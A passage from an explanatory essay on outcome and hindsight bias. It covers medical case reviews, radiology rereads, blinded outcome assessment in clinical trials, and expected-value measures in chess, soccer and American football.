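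A smaller British experiment used a scoring system like those in hospital case reviews. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a St Emlyn's blog post for emergency doctors, describes how Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) asked 93 doctors to score three cases for an imaginary hospital meeting. Each patient had gone home and then either recovered or died. For a patient with a swollen leg, doctors scored the care before discharge as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. For a patient with a headache, they scored it as adequate if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died. The outcome made no clear difference to the scores for a patient with chest pain. Senior doctors were just as susceptible to hindsight bias as junior ones.

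Banham-Hall and Stevens call this hindsight bias, although they measured ratings of care and not how foreseeable the deaths seemed. They worried that hospitals may overlook mistakes when patients survive. They also worried that, because British law requires hospitals to be open with families when care goes wrong, families may wrongly be told that a relative died because of an error. The doctors came from a single centre and may not have been typical. They also disagreed widely for reasons other than the outcome, since every case received scores from very poor to excellent.

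Knowing how a case ended can also change which faults reviewers find in the doctor's reasoning. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino, 2016), physicians with a special interest in diagnostic error, all members of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, read eight ambiguous cases and looked for biased reasoning. They reported twice as many biases when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong, even though the doctor's reasoning was the same.

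Perhaps this is because the doctor's mistake looks easier to avoid once the reviewer knows the answer. Millan, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of hindsight bias on the diagnosis of perioperative events*, described two emergencies to 113 anaesthesia staff, one with low blood pressure and one with low oxygen. Participants estimated the probability of three possible causes for each. For one emergency, the first sentence of the description told them which cause was correct, although the researchers had chosen it at random. For four of the six possible causes, participants who had been told it was correct were 1.8 to 3.7 times as likely to give it a higher probability. A reviewer who starts with the diagnosis may well conclude that the doctor should have thought of it.

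### Could the harsher reviewers be right?

Reviewers of real records are also harsher when patients do badly. *Physician-reviewers' perceptions and judgments about quality of care* (Weingart and colleagues, 2001) examined physicians' reviews of 1,134 Medicare patients' hospital stays in California and Connecticut, made using a structured implicit review form. The researchers deliberately included many patients with complications. Even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the cases, the physicians questioned the quality of care more often when the outcome was serious or fatal, when there had been a technical mishap, and when the documentation was inadequate.

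Unbiased reviewers could have produced the same pattern, because worse care harms more patients. In the invented hospital where unsound care doubles the risk of harm, a reviewer who spotted every fault and ignored every outcome would criticise 33 percent of the harmed patients' records and 18 percent of the others. Adjusting for how ill the patients were wouldn't remove this difference, because it comes from the care they received.

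Some of the extra harshness may be justified, because a bad outcome can also point to a fault that the record omits, such as a nicked blood vessel that the surgeon didn't mention. Weingart and colleagues' finding about inadequate documentation would fit this explanation, although poor notes are a fault in themselves.

However, a hidden fault can't explain the difference that Caplan and colleagues found. They wrote one of the two endings themselves, so the anaesthetist had done the same things in both versions, including anything missing from the file. Ratings based only on the quality of care should have been the same for both, apart from chance differences between the groups of reviewers.

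The reviewers didn't know that half of the endings were invented. Some may have been following a rule that works well with real files, where a permanent injury might suggest that something is missing from the file. A reviewer who is undecided about the care is easier to sway, which may be why endings have less influence when the care is clearly good or bad. So the experiment shows that knowing the outcome misled these reviewers about these cases, but not how often it misleads reviewers of real files. To work that out, researchers would need to know how often severe injuries follow hidden mistakes when the files look alike, which they can't learn from the files.

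### Reading old scans without the diagnosis

Missing information is less of a problem in radiology, because a second radiologist can look at the same image as the first. But according to a commentary by AHRQ, radiologists who know what happened to a patient still interpret chest X-rays differently from those who don't.

In *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, Hoogenboom, Engels and colleagues (2022) looked for early signs of cancer in scans taken between one month and three years before 71 patients at the Mayo Clinic in Florida were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. None of the original reports had clearly noted a mass in the pancreas. The researchers mixed these scans with scans of similar people who had not developed pancreatic cancer within three years, about four for every patient. Two radiologists then read them all without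 knowing who had later developed cancer.

On the CT scans, the two radiologists suspected a mass in 52 and 50 percent of the patients who later had cancer, and in only about 1 percent of the others. Without the scans of healthy people, a radiologist who suspected a mass in every scan would have appeared to find every missed cancer. In 23 of the 60 patients with CT scans, neither radiologist suspected a mass even though they were looking for one, so it would be hard to blame the original radiologist for missing those cancers.

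One of the two radiologists then learned who had developed cancer and where the tumour eventually appeared, and graded the original reports. Of the 48 CT reports available, the radiologist graded 14 as understandable misses and 13 as misses that should not have happened. The blind reading had shown which masses an expert could see, but the radiologist judged fault only after learning the diagnosis. A reviewer who didn't know the diagnosis might have graded the reports more leniently.

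A radiologist who reviews a scan without knowing the diagnosis is still in a slightly different position from the one who first read it. In Hoogenboom and colleagues' study, one in five of the CT scans came from someone who later had pancreatic cancer, and the reviewing radiologists were checking specifically for signs of it. The original radiologist might have been looking for something else.

The same difficulty arose in *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, in which radiologists re-examined mammograms of women with confirmed breast cancer. They classified 19 percent as showing a clearly visible tumour, but only 12 percent when they judged the images without clinical information. The researchers warn against assuming that all of the 19 percent were mistakes. The review contained a high proportion of difficult images, which probably made the radiologists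 more alert than in routine screening, where cancer is rare and therefore easier to miss.

### Does hiding the outcome make reviews more accurate?

If two groups of reviewers give the same care different average ratings because of what they were told about the patient's outcome, at least one group's ratings must be wrong. Reviewers who weren't told the outcome could also be wrong, and testing whether they are requires an independent standard of how good the care was.

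The best evidence comes from the experiment by Plaum and colleagues, who reused four of the American emergency cases in the Netherlands. The cases came with an intended level of quality, from excellent to poor, so it is possible to check which doctors' ratings matched it. The ending made no clear difference to ratings of the excellent care, in a headache case. In the other three cases, these were the shares of doctors who rated the care adequate:

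| Case | Intended quality | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Among doctors who weren't told the outcome, 84 percent approved of the good care and 31 percent approved of the below-average care. But among doctors who were told, 44 percent approved of good care that ended badly and 43 percent approved of below-average care that ended well. Hospital reviewers who know the outcomes might be unable to tell better care from worse in cases like these.

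Here, the doctors who didn't know the outcome gave more accurate ratings. However, the only standard for accuracy was the case writers' opinion. The short, invented cases were also less messy than real files and contained no hidden mistakes for an outcome to reveal.

The largest relevant comparison in real care involved hiding another person's opinion instead of the outcome. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analysed the mammograms of 1.1 million women in England. Two readers had examined each mammogram, and some second readers could see what the first had decided. When they couldn't, the readers called slightly fewer women back for further tests, with no clear change in the number of cancers they found. Of the women they called back, 22.1 percent had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent when the second reader could see the first one's decision. Blinding therefore seems to have prevented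 some false alarms. It may similarly help reviewers who would otherwise know the outcome, but this study didn't test that.

Hiding outcomes wouldn't solve every problem with peer review. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (2022) compared 136 medical centres run by the US Veterans Health Administration, using 13,515 reviews. In 2019 the share of reviews in which reviewers concluded that most experienced clinicians might or would have acted differently ranged from 3.5 percent at one centre to nearly 70 percent at another. These shares had no relationship with most measures of a centre's quality. The one exception was a measure of inpatient care, on which centres with a higher share of critical reviews scored better, the opposite of what one would expect.

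The best predictor of a centre's share was its share the year before. This may reflect local habits in how reviewers judge cases or in which cases the centre sends them. The study can't show how much outcome bias contributed, because it didn't compare reviewers who knew the outcome with reviewers who didn't. But unusually harsh reviewers would probably still be unusually harsh if the centre hid the outcomes from them.

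Fairness is partly separate from accuracy. If two doctors make the same mistake and only one patient is harmed, a reviewer who doesn't know the outcomes can't judge that patient's doctor more harshly because of the harm. But a careless doctor whose notes conceal a mistake may escape criticism that the outcome would have prompted. How often each happens in real reviews is unknown.

There is even less evidence about whether hiding outcomes from reviewers makes care safer. More accurate reviews would improve safety only if hospitals changed what they do in response. Researchers could test the effect on safety by randomly assigning hospitals to review cases with or without the outcomes, then comparing how many patients came to harm over the following years. No one seems to have run such a trial.

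### Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome

An easier alternative to removing the outcome from the file is to ask reviewers to disregard it. The Credentialing Resource Center's *Provide physician reviewers with guidance* (2026) asks them to judge whether a doctor's actions were appropriate "independent of the care outcome". But two of the six questions it suggests are about whether a delay or a communication problem "affected the patient's clinical condition", and reviewers can hardly answer those without considering what happened to the patient.

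Even with better questions, telling reviewers to ignore the outcome may not help much. Fischhoff found that people were largely unaware of how knowing an ending had changed their judgments, so they would have had little idea how much to correct for it. His students also failed to set the ending aside when he asked them to. The people Baron and Hershey questioned agreed that outcomes shouldn't count but still let outcomes affect their ratings.

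Asking reviewers to explain their scores may not solve the problem either. In the Dutch experiment with trainee doctors, van Sassen and colleagues had supervisors score each trainee, write down what the trainee did well and badly, and then score the trainee again without referring to the first score. Writing the feedback made no significant difference to the scores. But nobody had warned the supervisors about outcome bias, so combining a warning with written reasons might work better.

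None of these experiments directly compared clinicians who were told to ignore an outcome with clinicians who never saw it. Hiding the outcome is still the safer choice when the aim is to judge the decision and the record is reasonably complete, because it doesn't depend on reviewers noticing and correcting their own bias. The AHRQ commentary recommends hiding the outcome when classifying diagnostic mistakes and having an independent panel assess the care in a structured way.

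When everyone at a hospital meeting already knows that the patient died, St Emlyn's advises doctors to imagine other ways the case could have ended. Plaum and colleagues suggest examining cases whatever their outcome, which could also help hospitals find poor care that happened to do no harm.

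## What do clinical trials show about blinding the people who measure?

An assessor who knows which treatment each patient received tends to report a larger benefit than a blinded assessor does for the same patients, at least when the measurement requires judgment. Comparisons between separate trials show this difference less consistently, and some show none.

Clinical trials offer the largest body of evidence on what happens when a judge knows something that shouldn't affect the judgment, although blinding in a trial hides the treatment, not the result. A wound has either healed or not, so an assessor should reach the same answer regardless of whether they know which dressing the patient received. When an assessor's knowledge or expectations distort a measurement, this is called observer bias.

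### Two assessors, one patient

The best test of observer bias is a trial in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same outcome in the same patients. The treatment's effect is the same for both assessors, so a consistent difference between their judgments must come from the assessors or from how they worked.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) found 21 trials, covering 4,391 patients, with usable results from both blinded and unblinded assessors. All the outcomes were yes-or-no, and most were subjective, such as whether a wound or a fracture had healed. The paper calculated each trial's odds ratio twice, once from the blinded assessments and once from the unblinded ones. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment worked. The odds ratio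 is the odds in the treatment group divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 means that the treatment helped. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

Suppose that 100 patients with leg ulcers get a new dressing and another 100 get the usual one. A blinded assessor finds 40 unhealed ulcers in the first group and 50 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of

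(40 / 60) / (50 / 50) ≈ 0.67

An unblinded assessor with the average bias would arrive at about 0.43, for example by recording only 30 unhealed ulcers under the new dressing:

(30 / 70) / (50 / 50) ≈ 0.43

The new dressing now seems to prevent 20 failures instead of 10, although the assessors disagree about only 10 of the 200 patients.

In the real trials, unblinded assessors judged all patients more favorably than blinded assessors did, especially those who had received the experimental treatment. They recorded 18 percent fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35 percent fewer in the treatment groups. In a typical trial, the two assessors agreed on 78 percent of patients, and many of their disagreements cancelled out. Reclassifying about 3 percent of patients would have removed the bias. So two assessors can agree on most patients and still reach different conclusions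 about a treatment.

One often-cited trial tested plasma exchange, a way of filtering the blood, in people with multiple sclerosis. The treatment had a significant effect according to unblinded neurologists but not according to blinded ones. Changing the verdict on two of 140 patients would have removed the difference that Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated. They warn against overinterpreting this trial, because the discrepancy appeared at only some points in the trial and affected only one of the two treatments tested.

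### Scores and waiting times

Many trials score patients on a scale, such as one for illness severity. Researchers can compare results across scales by dividing the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. In 16 trials with subjective scales, Hróbjartsson's team found that blinded assessors measured a benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and that unblinded assessors exaggerated it by 0.23 on average, or about two thirds. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a benefit of 3.4 points with blinded assessors and 5.7 points with unblinded ones.

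Other trials measure the time until an event, such as a relapse. They report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two groups reach that event. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, found that the hazard ratio from unblinded assessors was on average 0.73 times the ratio from blinded assessors. If blinded assessors found that a drug cut the relapse rate by 20 percent, unblinded assessors would typically find a cut of about 42 percent.

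However, the figure of 0.73 comes from only seven of the 11 trials with usable results. The other four tested a drug for an eye infection, which the experimental group took by mouth and the control group received through a drip. In those trials the bias seemed to favour the control group, with a ratio of 1.33, perhaps because assessors expected the drip to work better. Across all 11 trials, the ratio was 0.88, and the confidence interval (0.69 to 1.12) included 1, which would mean no bias. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had good reason to separate the two groups, since biases in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. But the eye infection trials suggest that observer bias doesn't always favour the new treatment, and a reader who doesn't know what the assessors expected can't tell which treatment it favoured.

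### Comparing separate trials

Few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, so researchers more often compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that didn't. The largest recent project, MetaBLIND, made such comparisons within 142 meta-analyses, each of which combined trials on the same medical question (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*). The analysis of subjective outcomes judged by an observer included 397 trials, about half of them with blinded assessors. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, which means that the unblinded trials reported almost exactly the same benefit on average as the blinded ones. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.86 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a modest exaggeration or understatement of the benefit in unblinded trials.

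The difference also wasn't clearly larger for more subjective outcomes. The ratio was 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes and 1.10 for the most subjective, the opposite of what one would expect from observer bias, though both figures were imprecise. The researchers, who included Hróbjartsson, called the lack of a major effect surprising but still recommended blinding where it is feasible.

Three years later, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined MetaBLIND with other research. These are their results for blinding assessors in trials with yes-or-no outcomes:

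| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within trials (3 studies) | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 | Moderate |
| Between trials (12 studies) | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 | Low |
| Between trials, adjusted for other differences (1 study) | 1.04 | 0.88 to 1.22 | Very low |

The figures in the first two rows are close, so the two kinds of comparison sometimes agree. The last row is the outlier, and it appears to be based on MetaBLIND alone. But the figure of 0.82 isn't strong evidence either, because most of the studies behind it did little to account for other differences between the trials.

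The certainty ratings depend partly on the question asked. Pitre and colleagues rated their certainty that blinding changes the odds ratio by at least 10 percent, and they note that their ratings would have been higher if they had asked only whether blinding makes any difference. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) were more confident after looking at 41 studies in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They put the ratio for subjective outcomes at 0.69 and rated the certainty as high.

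### Why the two designs can disagree

Trials that blind their assessors also differ from other trials in other ways. In MetaBLIND, they were more likely to have kept the staff who enrolled patients from finding out which treatment the next patient would get. Moustgaard and colleagues would expect differences like this to make blinding look more important than it is. But they also describe a difference that could hide the effect of blinding. Trials designed to resemble everyday practice, with a wide range of patients and little control over whether they stick to the treatment, may find smaller benefits and may also be less likely to use blinding.

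Suppose that the true odds ratio is 0.70 in tightly controlled trials with blinded assessors and 0.875 in looser trials without them. If the unblinded assessors exaggerate by a factor of 0.8, the looser trials will report

0.875 × 0.8 = 0.70

Both groups of trials then report the same benefit, and blinding seems to make no difference, even though every unblinded trial is biased.

Errors in classifying trials as blinded or unblinded also tend to shrink the difference between them. Published reports often don't say who was blinded, and some assessors who start out blinded discover the treatment later. MetaBLIND also had to leave out medical questions on which every trial had blinded assessors, and those may be the questions where researchers had most reason to fear bias.

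Comparisons within trials avoid most of these problems, but trials with two sets of assessors are unusual and may not be typical. The two sets also sometimes worked differently, as when one examined a wound and the other saw only a photograph. Each of the 21 trials in the 2012 review had at least one such complication, although Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear sign that these affected the results.

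MetaBLIND's result suggests that unblinded assessors may not distort the medical literature much overall, which matters to someone deciding how much to trust the average published trial. Whether knowing something irrelevant changes a person's judgment is a different question, and comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients answers it more directly.

### How to blind an assessor when everyone else knows

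Patients know whether they have had surgery or talked to a therapist, and so do the people who treated them. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, notes that trials can often still blind the person who assesses the outcome, unless patients rate their own symptoms.

The simplest way to blind outcome assessment is to give the job to someone who has no other role in the patient's care. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials from four leading medical journals in which at least some of the people involved knew the treatments. Only 17 percent of the trials used independent assessors. Assessors were reportedly blinded in 71 percent of those trials, compared with 24 percent of the trials that relied on the patient's own clinicians. Overall, 26 percent of trials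 reported blinded assessment, and about half didn't report whether assessors were blinded.

Researchers can also send photographs, scans or recordings to specialists elsewhere. Pitre and colleagues' review includes a study of mid-stage cancer trials, in which local investigators reported significantly higher response rates than blinded central reviewers did.

If there is no image to send, a committee of experts may decide from a written summary whether a patient had, for example, a heart attack. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, warn that blinding the committee isn't enough, because a summary writer who knows the treatment may play some symptoms up and others down, which will bias the committee's decision. The same applies to a hospital that hides a patient's death from its reviewers but lets someone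 who knows about it summarise the case.

Kahan and colleagues also describe two British trials in which researchers couldn't fully blind the assessors, so they limited how much the assessors had to rely on judgment. One trial compared blood transfusion policies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Each hospital used the same policy for all its patients, so the staff knew which one it was. Doctors often diagnose further bleeding from symptoms such as vomiting blood, but the researchers counted it only if a doctor saw active bleeding during a procedure such as an endoscopy. This rule may have missed further bleeding in a few patients who were too ill for a procedure.

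The other trial compared two treatments for fluid around the lungs and counted how many patients needed the fluid drained again. If an X-ray showed that fluid filled at least a third of the space around the lung, the patient's own doctor could order the procedure. Otherwise the doctor had to agree on the decision with a colleague who didn't know which treatment the patient had received, and the trial's chief investigator, also blinded, settled any disagreement.

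Trials of psychological treatments are especially hard to blind because a patient can reveal the treatment with a passing remark about therapy. O’Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 trials from leading psychiatry journals. Assessors were blinded in 44 of them, but only 27 of those reports explained how. The most common approach, used in 16 trials, was to reduce the risk that patients would reveal their treatment, usually by asking them not to mention it. Eleven trials had a way to replace an assessor who found out or to have a blinded colleague rate a recording of the interview. Some kept assessors in a separate building or sent them out of meetings before anyone discussed treatment. One trial considered room bookings, since an assessor who sees a patient arrive for therapy knows which group they are in.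 Eleven of the 27 reports described only one kind of precaution, though the researchers may have taken others.

In half of the 52 trials, the main outcome was a questionnaire about the patient's own symptoms or experiences. Blinding the person who collects the questionnaire may prevent some influence on the answers, but the patient makes the judgment and usually knows which treatment they received.

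### What carries over to judging decisions

An assessor who knows the treatment may hope that it works, while a reviewer who knows that a patient died may feel that someone should have prevented it. Because these pressures differ, we can't use the size of observer bias in trials to estimate the size of outcome bias in case reviews. But in both, we expect bias to be worse when the judge has more room for interpretation and more at stake.

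The trials only partly support this. In the 2012 review, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.55 for highly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but the overall trend could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.27). Hróbjartsson and colleagues also found no sign that bias grew with the unblinded assessor's involvement in the trial (*p* = 0.60), which they used as a proxy for how much the assessor wanted the treatment to succeed. They rated subjectivity and involvement without seeing how blinded and unblinded assessors compared, using copies of the trial reports with those comparisons blanked out. With only 21 trials, they could have missed a real pattern, and involvement is a crude measure of what an assessor hopes to find.

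The evidence that bias varies from trial to trial is clearer. The ratio of odds ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, although some of that spread must be chance. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using their average to correct an individual trial's results. The overview *Blinding in Clinical Trials* likewise warns that no analysis can reliably remove this kind of bias afterwards. A hospital would face the same difficulty if it let reviewers see how each case ended and then raised the scores of cases that ended badly by a fixed amount. The adjustment would be too large for some reviewers and too small for others, and the hospital wouldn't know which.

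## Can a model's expected value stand in for the result, as in chess and sport?

In chess, a model's expected value can usually stand in for the result, because computer programs play far better than any human and can score each move by how much it changed the player's chances of winning. Models of team sports can score some decisions in the same way, but they are based on less data and often can't show which option was better. Medicine, research and policy mostly lack what is needed for such a model.

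### How a chess engine scores a move

Suppose White carelessly loses a knight in an equal position, but Black later runs out of time and White wins. The result doesn't show White's mistake, but a chess engine, a program that analyses positions and chooses moves, would find it.

The engine tries White's possible moves, Black's replies to each, White's replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of these sequences, then works backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move. Most positions offer 20 to 40 moves, so the number of sequences soon becomes unmanageable. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, discards over 90 percent of moves as unpromising and searches the important ones more deeply, according to its FAQ. It therefore sometimes misses a short checkmate that a simpler, exhaustive search would find.

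Engines give their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score isn't a probability, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out, so someone has to convert it. Lichess, a chess website, uses this formula:

winning chances (%) = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns)) − 1)

White's winning chances are 50 percent in an equal position and fall to about 25 percent after a careless move that loses 300 centipawns. A player who is 900 centipawns ahead and loses 300 only drops from about 96 to 90 percent, which is why Lichess judges moves by how much they reduce winning chances.

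By this measure, no move can improve a player's chances, because the score of a position already accounts for the best move available. The best a player can do is keep the score unchanged. The average drop in score per move then measures how well someone played, regardless of who won.

### Rating players by their moves

Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, used this idea to compare 14 world champions, many of whom never met. They analysed more than 37,000 positions from world championship matches with the chess engine Crafty and measured how far each champion's moves fell short of Crafty's choices. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss overall. The best performance in a single match was Vladimir Kramnik's against Garry Kasparov in 2000, with an average loss of 0.09 pawns per move.

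Capablanca preferred simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

Crafty was weaker than some of the champions it was used to judge. Guid and Bratko replied that its occasional errors would cancel out over so many positions. That holds for random errors, but an engine that consistently undervalued bold attacks would underrate every attacking player, however many moves it examined. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* also notes that the champions' ranking changed with how far ahead Crafty searched.

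Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a stronger engine, Rybka 3, and compared every reasonable move in a position instead of only the one played and the best one. They wanted to know whether the quality of players' moves matched their Elo ratings, which come from the results of games. Each group of games was between players with nearly the same rating. These are some of their figures for 2006 to 2009:

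| Elo rating | Moves that matched the engine's first choice | Average loss per move (adjusted, in pawns) |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 (world elite) | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

The adjustment gives less weight to losses when one side is already well ahead, since players care less about small differences then.

Judging moves also makes it possible to compare players from different periods, which results can't do because Elo ratings only compare players with their contemporaries. Players rated 2500 were about as good in the late 2000s as in the late 1970s, although many people had suspected that the rating had become easier to earn. They lost an average of 0.068 pawns per move in the late 1970s, 0.069 in the early 1990s and 0.071 in the late 2000s.

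Judging moves also provides much more data. *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (Regan, 2012) notes that a professional may play only 50 games a year. If an engine can assess 30 of the player's moves in each game, that gives 1,500 decisions to judge instead of 50 results.

At the settings Regan and Haworth used, Rybka was probably about as strong as the best players in their sample, so it may have marked down some good moves. This matters less with current engines. Stockfish's FAQ says that the gap between the engine and human players is now too large to measure, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is stronger still.

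### When the best move is too hard to find

A stronger engine is still an imperfect judge of human decisions, because it scores a move on the assumption that perfect play will follow. Suppose that a player can choose between a sharp move worth 60 percent and a quiet one worth 52 percent. The sharp move works only if the player finds several difficult moves afterwards. The player has an even chance of finding them, and otherwise the winning chances fall to 20 percent. For this player, the sharp move is really worth

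0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 percent

The engine would charge the player 8 points for choosing the quiet move, although it was the better choice by 12.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, describes how quickly such difficulties add up. In this model, the chance of choosing the better of two moves depends on the gap between their scores and on the smallest gap that the player can reliably notice:

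p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap / threshold))

Barthelemy sets the threshold at about 10 centipawns for an expert and 100 for a beginner. If a plan requires a player to foresee eight best moves in a row, counting both sides' moves, and each is 50 centipawns better than the alternative, the expert has a 95 percent chance of getting them all right and the beginner has a 2 percent chance.

Results from real games also suggest that the engine's score leaves something out. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish scores as equal, and over 16 million occasions when Lichess players reached them. After adjusting for the players' ratings, Park found that many positions favoured one side, typically by about two percentage points. The same positions tended to favour the same side in a separate group of accounts, so this wasn't just chance. However, players who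 choose a particular opening may know it unusually well, so the positions themselves may not be the cause.

Average loss also depends on which positions a player gets into. In *Ailed* (2026), players rated about 1100 lost an average of 96.8 centipawns per move when they were in trouble and 54.5 when they were ahead. A player who faces strong opponents will be in trouble more often, and so may look worse than an equally good player who faces weak ones.

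Baseball has a similar problem with what players can see. Batters and catchers in Major League Baseball can challenge an umpire's call on a pitch, and a tracking system then settles it to a fraction of an inch. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) models the decision using what a player could have perceived. In its main example, the player's impression is that the umpire was wrong by 2.43 inches, but that impression is so imprecise that the probability of a wrong call is only 39 percent. A player who lets such a call stand may have decided sensibly, even if a challenge would have succeeded.

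### Expected goals

Football results are a poor guide to how well a team played, because an average match has only two or three goals. Analysts therefore use expected goals, the probability that a shot will go in, given details such as its distance and angle and the positions of the defenders. A shot with a 30% chance of going in counts as 0.3 of a goal whether or not it goes in.

Bajons and Kook (2025), in *Rethinking player evaluation in sports*, built such a model from 45,197 shots in Europe's five biggest leagues, 4,308 of them goals. The model does not account for who took the shot, so subtracting a player's expected goals from their actual goals gives a rough measure of their finishing. A striker who scores twice from ten shots worth 0.1 each is one goal above expectation. But an average finisher would score two or more goals from those shots about 26 percent of the time by luck alone.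 Pipping-Gamón, Feng and Sabin (2025), in *Beyond Expected Goals*, found that a player's figure in one season barely predicts their figure in the next, with a correlation of about 0.12.

Expected goals is also a poor measure of decisions, because it values the shot, not the choice to shoot. Taking a shot worth 0.03 expected goals is a bad decision if a pass would have been worth 0.05, but a good one if the player was about to lose the ball.

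The standard model also ignores danger that doesn't lead to a shot. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues describe a match in 2025 in which Real Madrid's Rodrygo shot from 35 yards, which counted as about 0.03 expected goals. Moments later a cross narrowly missed three attackers in front of the goal, which counted as nothing. In another match, Orlando City had four shots in about five seconds, worth 0.05, 0.52, 0.68 and 0.38. They add up to 1.63 expected goals, although one attack can produce only one goal. If the four chances were independent, the probability of scoring from at least one would be

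1 − 0.95 × 0.48 × 0.32 × 0.62 ≈ 0.91

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues instead estimate, throughout each attack, the probability that a shot will come in the next second and the probability that it would go in. They combine these estimates so that no attack is worth more than one goal. One version of their measure predicted teams' later scoring better than ordinary expected goals did on 70 of 114 matchdays.

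### Judging a fourth-down decision

In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it fails, the other team takes over where the ball is. Most teams therefore kick on fourth down, either punting the ball far downfield or trying for a field goal, which is worth three points. They can instead "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards.

Suppose that a coach has to choose between going for it and punting. The attempt has a 55 percent chance of success. The team's chances of winning the game will be 60 percent if it succeeds, 42 percent if it fails and 50 percent if the team punts. Going for it is therefore worth

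0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 42 = 51.9 percent

In this case, going for it has an expected value 1.9 points higher than punting, so it is the right decision even if it fails. Baseline Scenario (2009), a blog, complains that commentators routinely call a failed attempt a bad decision when it was a good one that didn't work out.

A critic might object that the team's chance of success was lower than 55 percent. The break-even rate shows how much lower it would have to be:

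(50 − 42) / (60 − 42) ≈ 44.4 percent

Someone who puts the chance at 50 percent should still agree with the coach. But the decision is more sensitive to the other estimates. If punting really leaves the team with a 52 percent chance of winning, the coach should have punted.

In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2006) compared professional coaches' decisions with a model of this kind. The model valued each field position as the points a team could expect to score from there, minus the points its opponent could expect to score. Romer used data from 732 games between 1998 and 2000, but only from the first quarter, when teams can reasonably try to outscore their opponents without worrying about the clock.

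In one of Romer's examples, a team is on fourth down, two yards from the goal line. A field goal is almost certain to bring three points. A touchdown brings seven and has about a three-in-seven chance, so both options are worth about three points immediately. But if the team tries for a touchdown and fails, the opponents start near their own goal line, while after a score they receive a kickoff and usually start much further forward. Romer calculated that a team should try for the touchdown if its chance of scoring one is more than about 18 percent, and that trying adds about three percentage points to its chances of winning. All nine teams that faced this decision in the sample kicked.

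Across the whole field, the model favoured going for it on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. Teams went for it on only nine of the 1,604 fourth downs where the model favoured kicking. Coaches may have expected to be blamed for failed attempts, but Romer's data can't show whether outcome bias among fans and team owners was the reason.

Teams so rarely went for it that Romer had to estimate the chance of success from third-down plays, which may differ from fourth-down attempts. This problem can arise wherever people avoid an option, because there are few results to show how well it would have worked.

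### How certain are the recommendations?

Modern models estimate the chances of winning directly, usually from the results of past games. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, argue that analysts trust these estimates too much. Their data included 229,635 first-down plays from only 4,101 games, and every play in a game has the same winner. The plays therefore contain much less information about winning than the same number of independent plays would.

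Brill and colleagues measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They created 101 alternative datasets by drawing games at random from the real data, so that some games appeared several times and others not at all. They also resampled the drives within each game. They then fitted a new model to each dataset and counted how many of the models agreed on the best decision. If at least 83 percent agreed, they called the recommendation confident, and if fewer than 67 percent did, they called it uncertain.

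One of Brill and colleagues' examples is a fourth down from a 2023 game between the New England Patriots and the Indianapolis Colts. The Patriots were four points behind, with three yards to gain and 17 to the end zone. A well-known public model gave a strong recommendation to go for it, rating it 3.6 percentage points better than a field goal. Brill and colleagues' model estimated the advantage at 1.1 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −4 to 5, and 44 percent of the alternative models rated the field goal higher. The data don't justify condemning either choice.

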